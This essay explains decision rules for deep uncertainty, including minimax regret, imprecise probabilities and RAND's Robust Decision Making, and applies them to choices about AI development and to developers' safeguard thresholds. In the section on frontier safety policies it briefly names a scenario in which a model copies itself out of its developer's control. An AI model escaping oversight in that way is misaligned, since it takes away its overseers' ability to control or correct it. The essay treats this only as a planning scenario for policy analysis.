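An adviser who maximises expected utility needs a probability that alignment is easy. If she puts it at 0.6, proceeding has an expected utility of 60, a staged release 54 and halting 40, so she recommends proceeding.

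The *maximin* rule selects the policy whose worst outcome is best, without using probabilities. Halting guarantees 40, while a staged release could yield 30 and proceeding could yield nothing, so maximin selects halting.

The statistician Leonard Savage thought maximin too pessimistic, and in 1951 he suggested looking at regret instead. The regret of a policy in a given state is the difference between its utility and that of the best policy in that state. *Minimax regret* selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write the rule as

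min over *c* of { max over *s* of [ max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*) ] }

where *c* and *d* are policies, *s* is a state and *w* is the resulting welfare. In the example, the regrets are:

| Policy | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Staged release | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Halt | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Minimax regret therefore selects a staged release. Three advisers could agree on every number in the original table and still recommend three different policies. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus against choosing a dominated option, but no agreement on how to choose among the rest. None of these three policies dominates another, so the rule against dominated options does not decide between them.

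Climate economists have used these rules for years. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), maximin is often too conservative for climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain numbers within each model of the climate and the economy, but uses minimax regret to choose a policy across the models because there are no agreed probabilities for the models themselves.

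### Sets of probabilities

Advisers who can't agree on one probability may still agree on a range. Suppose they accept that the chance of easy alignment, *p*, is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7. Imprecise probabilities represent this as a set containing every probability function that gives *p* a value in that range. Philosophers sometimes compare the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The members calculate the expected utilities as follows:

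Proceed: 100*p*

Staged release: 30 + 40*p*

Halt: 40

Halting is best if *p* is below 0.25, a staged release is best between 0.25 and 0.5, and proceeding is best above 0.5. Each policy therefore has some support on the committee. Theorists have proposed several ways of turning these opinions into a decision:

| Rule | What it permits | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Any policy that is best for at least one member | All three |
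| Maximal | Any policy unless every member prefers the same alternative to it | All three |
| Conservative | Only a policy that is best for every member | None |
| MaxMinEU | The policy with the highest minimum expected utility | Halt (40, against 38 and 20) |
| HurwiczEU, equal weights | The policy with the highest average of its minimum and maximum expected utility | Staged release (48, against 45 and 40) |

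Under the Maximal rule, the committee's preferences are incomplete because it lacks evidence. Thornley, by contrast, wants to give AI agents incomplete preferences on purpose.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, think all these rules give too much power to individual committee members. The Liberal rule permits a policy if even one member supports it, however many others think it would be a disaster, while the Conservative rule lets one member veto it. MaxMinEU and HurwiczEU depend only on the most pessimistic and most optimistic assessments. Suppose two tax policies do about equally well when markets work perfectly and equally badly when they fail completely, but one does much better when markets fail moderately. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer that policy because it is more robust, but MaxMinEU and HurwiczEU may not favour it.

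### Doing well enough in most cases

*Robust satisficing* takes more of the committee into account. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. In the committee version, each member approves every policy whose expected utility reaches a threshold, and the policy with the most approvals wins. If every value of *p* between 0.2 and 0.7 has equal weight, the approvals are:

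| Threshold | Proceed | Staged release | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 70% | 100% | 100% | Staged release or halt |
| 40 | 60% | 90% | 100% | Halt |
| 45 | 50% | 65% | 0% | Staged release |
| 55 | 30% | 15% | 0% | Proceed |

Each policy is recommended at some threshold for what counts as good enough, so people who disagreed about the probability of easy alignment may now disagree about the threshold. That may still be progress, because a government can debate how much it is willing to lose even when it cannot settle how hard alignment is. But the choice of threshold needs justification too, since moving it by only five or ten points can reverse the recommendation.

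### Robust Decision Making at RAND

Robust satisficing is associated with *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), a method that Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed around 2000 at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. Analysts using RDM simulate hundreds or thousands of possible futures on a computer and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. Traditional scenario planners instead write detailed stories about two or three futures.

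Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with a study of climate policy by David Robalino and Lempert (2000). Robalino and Lempert first built a simulation in which people and firms with different preferences decide how much energy to use. These decisions affect the economy, which affects later decisions. The researchers then chose three policies to compare: a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and both together.

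Next, the researchers used data and theory to limit the values that the numbers in the model could take. Some were well known, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, which they set at 280 parts per million. For others they had only a range. There were far too many possible combinations to simulate, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that represented the rest reasonably well. They identified the five numbers that mattered most for the decision, varied these, and held the others at their average values.

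The regret of each policy was calculated in every simulated future. The combined policy could do better than a tax alone if people had different preferences and either the new technologies became more productive as their use expanded or people learned about them by adopting them.

Robalino and Lempert turned to probabilities only after this. They mapped which policy was better for each combination of two probabilities, the probability that climate damage would be high and the probability that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions. The combined policy was better when both were moderate or large. A map like this can end some disputes, because people who disagree about the exact probabilities may still fall in the same region. In the AI example, advisers who put *p* at 0.55 and 0.95 would both recommend proceeding, so they would not need to settle their disagreement.

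Finally, the analysts search the full range of futures for cases where the recommended policy fails. If they find any, they can revise the policy and repeat the analysis. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of flood defences. Analysts might test several walls against many possible futures, see when each one fails, and then try an arrangement that nobody had considered. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* describes a case in which seven American states used RDM when they worked together on the Colorado River Basin's water supply.

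The revised policy is often an *adaptive plan*, which specifies a first step, what to watch for, and what to do if it happens. In the AI example, suppose the government could run a pilot that costs 5 and reveals whether alignment is easy. It would proceed if alignment is easy, yielding 95, and halt if it is hard, yielding 35. The plan's expected utility is therefore 35 + 60*p*, which is higher than that of any of the three original policies for every value of *p* from 0.2 to 0.7, so the whole committee could agree on it.

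Analysts would then look for conditions in which the plan fails, such as an unreliable pilot. If the pilot indicates that alignment is easy when it is hard, the government will proceed and end up with −5. Once the pilot misses more than about 22% of hard cases, the most pessimistic committee members would rather halt. The government can then concentrate on the narrower question of whether the pilot's miss rate is below that threshold. The plan also assumes that nothing irreversible happens during the pilot.

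### Whether robust satisficing hides a probability

Advocates of robust decision making (RDM) say they favor robustness because nobody knows the probabilities. Yet robust satisficing seems to need a way to measure how wide a range of futures a policy can handle. Suppose one policy is good enough in 750 of 1,000 simulated futures and another in 600. An analyst who prefers the first on that basis has given every future the same weight.

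In 1972, the operations researchers Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta pointed out that their own robustness rule gives the same results as expected utility theory if every outcome is equally probable and utility is 1 for an acceptable outcome and 0 for any other. So the rule is a special case of the theory it was meant to replace, with a crude utility function and equal probabilities that nobody has justified.

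The committee version has a similar problem, because someone has to assign weights to the members before saying that 65% of them approve of a staged release. Savage argued that anyone who weights probabilities in this way has a single probability after all. If every value of *p* between 0.2 and 0.7 gets equal weight, the average is 0.45. At that value, a staged release is worth 48, proceeding 45 and halting 40, so the adviser could maximise expected utility without a threshold.

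Mogensen and Thorstad reply that Savage's argument works if one committee member is right and the weights represent each member's chance of being right. But many philosophers who use imprecise probabilities think that incomplete evidence supports no precise probability. On their view, none of the members is right. The weights then measure how much of the available opinion supports a policy, like a share of the vote, and can't be averaged into a probability.

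Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is. Writers on RDM often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. And the reply doesn't help analysts who count simulated futures, as most users of RDM do, because exactly one future will happen. For them, equal weights look very much like equal probabilities. An analyst could try several sets of weights and check whether the recommendation changes, but if it does, the analyst still has to choose between them.

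### What voting theory adds

The committee could also count only each member's first choice. Martin Starr's *domain criterion*, which inspired RDM, selects the policy that is best for the largest share of probability functions. With *p* between 0.2 and 0.7, a staged release is best for 50% of the committee, proceeding for 40% and halting for 10%. The criterion therefore selects a staged release, and it requires no threshold.

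Mogensen and Thorstad object that this rule is vulnerable to vote-splitting, as elections are when two similar candidates run against a third. Suppose officials add a slower version of the staged release, worth 60 if alignment is easy and 35 if it is hard. The slower version is now best for 27% of the committee, the original for 33%, and proceeding, as before, for 40%, so proceeding wins. Adding a more cautious option has made the least cautious policy win. Under robust satisficing with a threshold of 45, members can approve both versions, and the original staged release still wins with 65%.

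Minimax regret has a related weakness. Suppose someone proposes an all-out race that would be worth 150 if alignment is easy and −100 if it is hard. If alignment is easy, every other policy is now compared with 150 instead of 100. The largest regret of a staged release rises from 30 to 80, that of halting from 60 to 110, and that of proceeding only from 40 to 50. The race has a largest regret of 140, so the rule doesn't select it. But the rule now selects proceeding instead of a staged release, just because somebody added a reckless option. In AI policy, where companies and campaigners help decide which options receive attention, this could be easy to exploit.

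RDM analysts usually define "good enough" as having a small regret, so their version of robust satisficing has the same weakness. Lempert and his colleagues defend using regret on the grounds that decision-makers don't want their choice to look foolish afterwards beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad would instead use a fixed threshold, which they say also suits catastrophes better. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable whatever policy was chosen, no policy would have any regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

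This supports robust satisficing over the domain criterion but not over every other rule. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that some other voting method might be better. They also point out that nobody has evidence of how well RDM works over the long run, since it is recent and the results of the policies it is used for will take decades to appear.

### Missing data and superintelligence

A set of probabilities needs a basis. The economist Charles Manski has spent decades working out what range of conclusions incomplete data can support. Suppose a company reviews 60% of the records of its AI agents' work and finds serious rule-breaking in 1% of them. If it knows nothing about the other 40%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.6% (if none of those records contains rule-breaking) to 40.6% (if all do). Reviewing more records in the same way will not remove this uncertainty if some kinds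 are always left out. The company may have reviewed only routine jobs, so assuming the same 1% rate for the unreviewed records could be wrong. A weaker assumption, that their rate is at most five percentage points higher than in the reviewed records, puts the overall rate between 0.6% and 3%.

Dominitz and Manski apply this approach to an American election poll from May 2024, to which fewer than 1.4% of people responded. Among those who did, 54.4% supported Donald Trump. With no assumption about everyone else, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters get a precise figure by assuming that people who don't respond resemble those who do, which Dominitz and Manski do not find credible.

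Dominitz and Manski use this problem to ask what superintelligence would have to achieve. They think the intelligent part of making a decision is drawing up a realistic list of possible states, rather than calculating expected utility or regret, which a machine can already do quickly. The list has to cover the real possibilities to avoid overconfidence, without including everything imaginable, which would throw away good information. They see no sign that today's machine-learning systems will draw up such lists better than people when data are missing, because researchers in that field usually assume that missing data resemble the observed data.

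Their evidence comes from published research on machine learning. They did not give a current AI system missing-data problems and compare its assumptions with those of human experts, so their paper is weak evidence about what the newest systems can do. They accept that a different kind of AI might one day find a better way of deciding under uncertainty. They find minimax regret appealing because it limits how far a decision can fall short of the best one, but they treat it as one reasonable rule among several and do not use it to choose a policy on AI.

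Data on the effects of AI policies are missing because if a country halts a project, nobody will observe what would have happened had it proceeded. Medical researchers can reduce this problem by randomly assigning treatments to patients, but there is only one world in which to launch a superintelligence. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls confident predictions without adequate support "incredible certitude". He uses "dueling certitudes" for the contradictory predictions experts make when they start from different assumptions. He argues that officials can compare policies across all the theories that fit the evidence without first accepting one of them.

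### Proposals for AI policy

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) makes the most direct proposal to use RDM for AI. Leading AI companies publish safety policies that list the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the precautions they will take. Mengesha argues that these policies focus on preventing harm and contain little about what happens if prevention fails. The triggers for precautions are also internal to each company and limited to separate categories of danger. They don't clearly cover a model that copies itself out of the company's control but then fails to improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory.

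Mengesha recommends adding robustness standards to these policies and using RDM to test them against hundreds of plausible futures. He also proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans stating what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger the response, and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company might also put up a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

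Plans for responding to a disaster could be useful even if companies disagree about how likely one is, because each company can still state what it would do. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was needed. Publishing responses in advance might reduce similar uncertainty among companies, but they have reasons not to commit themselves. They would bear most of the costs while the benefits would be spread across society, and vague plans leave them more room to negotiate.

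Analysts could test these plans together in an exploratory model, varying how fast AI improves, how often tests miss dangerous behaviour, whether a war interrupts chip production in Taiwan, and whether rival countries respect a pause. After thousands of simulations, they might find that a staged-release rule fails mainly when tests are poor and a rival is close behind. Officials would then know to monitor those two conditions. The simulations would be no more reliable than their assumptions about how companies and governments react, which for AI are much less certain than the physics of a river.

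No one appears to have published a full RDM analysis of an actual AI policy. RAND instead studies AI emergencies through exercises in which people act out their responses. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Girven, one of the RAND team, says the programme has run 52 exercises drawn from nine scenarios, and that they aim to prepare people rather than predict events. These exercises can reveal hesitation and confusion that a simulation would miss, but nine scenarios cover far fewer possibilities than thousands of simulated futures.

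Other work shares the aims of RDM. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. This strategy resembles robust satisficing with a fixed threshold, because it aims to stay above the level of disaster in as many futures as possible. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes a general case for using several models, learning over time and involving the public in the analysis. He argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust in experts when the world is changing fast. His subject is the rapid growth of human activity since the middle of the twentieth century, so the paper supports the method but does not test it on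 AI.

### Objections and replies

The philosopher John Broome makes the simplest case for avoiding all these rules. He accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't determine precise probabilities, but recommends making the best estimates we can and maximising expected value anyway. A rule that ignores probabilities can waste good evidence. If tests raised the chance of easy alignment to 0.95, proceeding would have an expected value of 95, compared with 68 for a staged release and 40 for halting. Maximin would still select halting, and minimax regret would still select a staged release, because the tests change only the probabilities.

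Defenders of imprecise probabilities can avoid this objection by applying their rules to a set of probabilities that shrinks as evidence comes in. If the tests narrowed the range to between 0.9 and 0.99, proceeding would be the better choice even under the cautious MaxMinEU rule. Mogensen and Thorstad also describe an intuition against Broome's advice, that a policy which is best according to one rough estimate may be disastrous according to others that fit the evidence equally well. An adviser who guesses 0.6 recommends proceeding, but if a better-informed adviser would have said 0.2, proceeding was worth only 20, half as much as halting. Broome could answer that any rule can turn out badly and that a best guess at least uses all the available information.

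Even people who reject probabilities face a problem in deciding which states to list, because adding one can change the recommended policy. Suppose an official adds to the original table a third state in which a careless rival overtakes anyone who slows down. In that state, proceeding yields 20, a staged release −10 and halting −50. Maximin now selects proceeding instead of halting. The official only has to show that the new state belongs on the list, not that it is likely. Minimax regret still selects a staged release, but adding other states could change its recommendation too.

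In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone deciding whether to deploy an advanced AI system should describe how they framed the decision and explain why they framed it that way, so that other people could challenge it. They tried their method on an imaginary robotics company and on the argument that building superintelligence would kill everyone. They have not yet tested it with actual decision-makers, and even a careful explanation can't cover possibilities that nobody has thought of.

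RDM partly addresses such possibilities by encouraging participants to suggest new futures and policies as they go. Mogensen and Thorstad also mention the argument that a policy which does well enough in many known scenarios is more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, though they aren't sure they accept it. The argument is plausible when the unknown scenarios resemble the known ones, as an unusual flood resembles an ordinary one, but less so for a superintelligence, which might create problems unlike any the analysts had simulated.

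A different objection is that imprecise probabilities may leave almost everything permitted. Greaves uses the term *cluelessness* for the difficulty of judging acts whose long-term effects are large and hard to predict. Sometimes the unknown effects are as likely to favour one act as the other, so they cancel out in expectation. Getting out of one side of the bed rather than the other may greatly change the distant future, but you have no reason to expect either side to turn out better. In harder cases, we have serious reasons for each act and no clear way to weigh them. Slowing AI down might allow time for safety research, but it might also let a less careful country take the lead. If a reasonable set of probabilities includes some that favour slowing AI down and some that favour speeding it up, the Liberal and Maximal rules allow a government to do either.

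These rules still exclude some policies. Every member of the committee would rank a halt that also wasted money, and so yielded 35 in either state, below an ordinary halt. But the rules don't determine whether the minister should halt the project at all. MaxMinEU and robust satisficing would, but the first relies on the most pessimistic members and the second on a debatable threshold. The minister could also look for a new option that everyone prefers, as with the pilot. Or she could accept that the evidence doesn't settle the matter and leave it to a fair political process, which would at least address Häggström's complaint that nobody has asked the public.

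### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

AI companies face a smaller version of this problem whenever they release a model. They set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards for models that cross them. Tests often don't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. One policy is to apply the safeguards unless the company can rule the capability out. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the stronger safeguards without having established that the model needed them.

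A company that applies safeguards because it can't rule out danger is in effect following a decision rule called MaxMinEU, as an invented example shows. Suppose applying the safeguards lowers utility by 2, and releasing a dangerous model without them lowers it by 100. A company that maximised expected utility would apply them if the chance that the model is dangerous was above 2%. Suppose its evaluators' estimates of this chance range from 0.5% to 10%. Evaluators with estimates below 2% would leave the safeguards off, and those with estimates above 2% would apply them. A company that applies them because it can't rule out the danger is acting on the highest estimates. MaxMinEU recommends the same choice because the lowest expected utility is −10 without the safeguards and −2 with them.

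Maximin also favours safeguards in this case, because the worst possible outcome is −100 without them and −2 with them. Minimax regret favours them too. These cautious rules start to disagree as the precaution requires a larger sacrifice. Suppose no safeguard is good enough and the company would have to withhold the model, at a loss of 30. MaxMinEU now favours release, because even the most worried evaluators expect a loss of only 10 from it. Maximin and minimax regret still favour withholding the model. If withholding it means a loss of 60, minimax regret favours release too, and only maximin favours withholding. A company's promise to act whenever it "cannot rule out" a danger therefore doesn't specify how much the company would give up to avoid that danger.

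The phrase "rule out" also needs a standard of proof. No test can show with certainty that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so if "rule out" required certainty, a developer would have to apply its strictest safeguards to every model. If it means showing that the capability is sufficiently unlikely, someone has to decide what probability is low enough. The rule does have the advantage of putting the burden of proof on the developer. A developer with poor tests must pay for safeguards it may not need, which gives it a reason to improve the tests. But the developer usually also judges whether its tests have succeeded, and it has a financial reason to be easily satisfied, especially when the alternative is to withhold a valuable model.

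Competition can weaken the rule further. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them. A company could argue that its own precautions achieve less once a rival has released an equally dangerous model. In the example, the loss it can prevent falls from 100 to perhaps 20, so safeguards that cost 2 become worthwhile at a probability of 10% instead of 2%. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. Mengesha thinks such rules should be transparent and depend on stated conditions, and he accepts that this clause meets both requirements, but he describes it as a relaxation of commitments and not as a plan for dealing with the harm.
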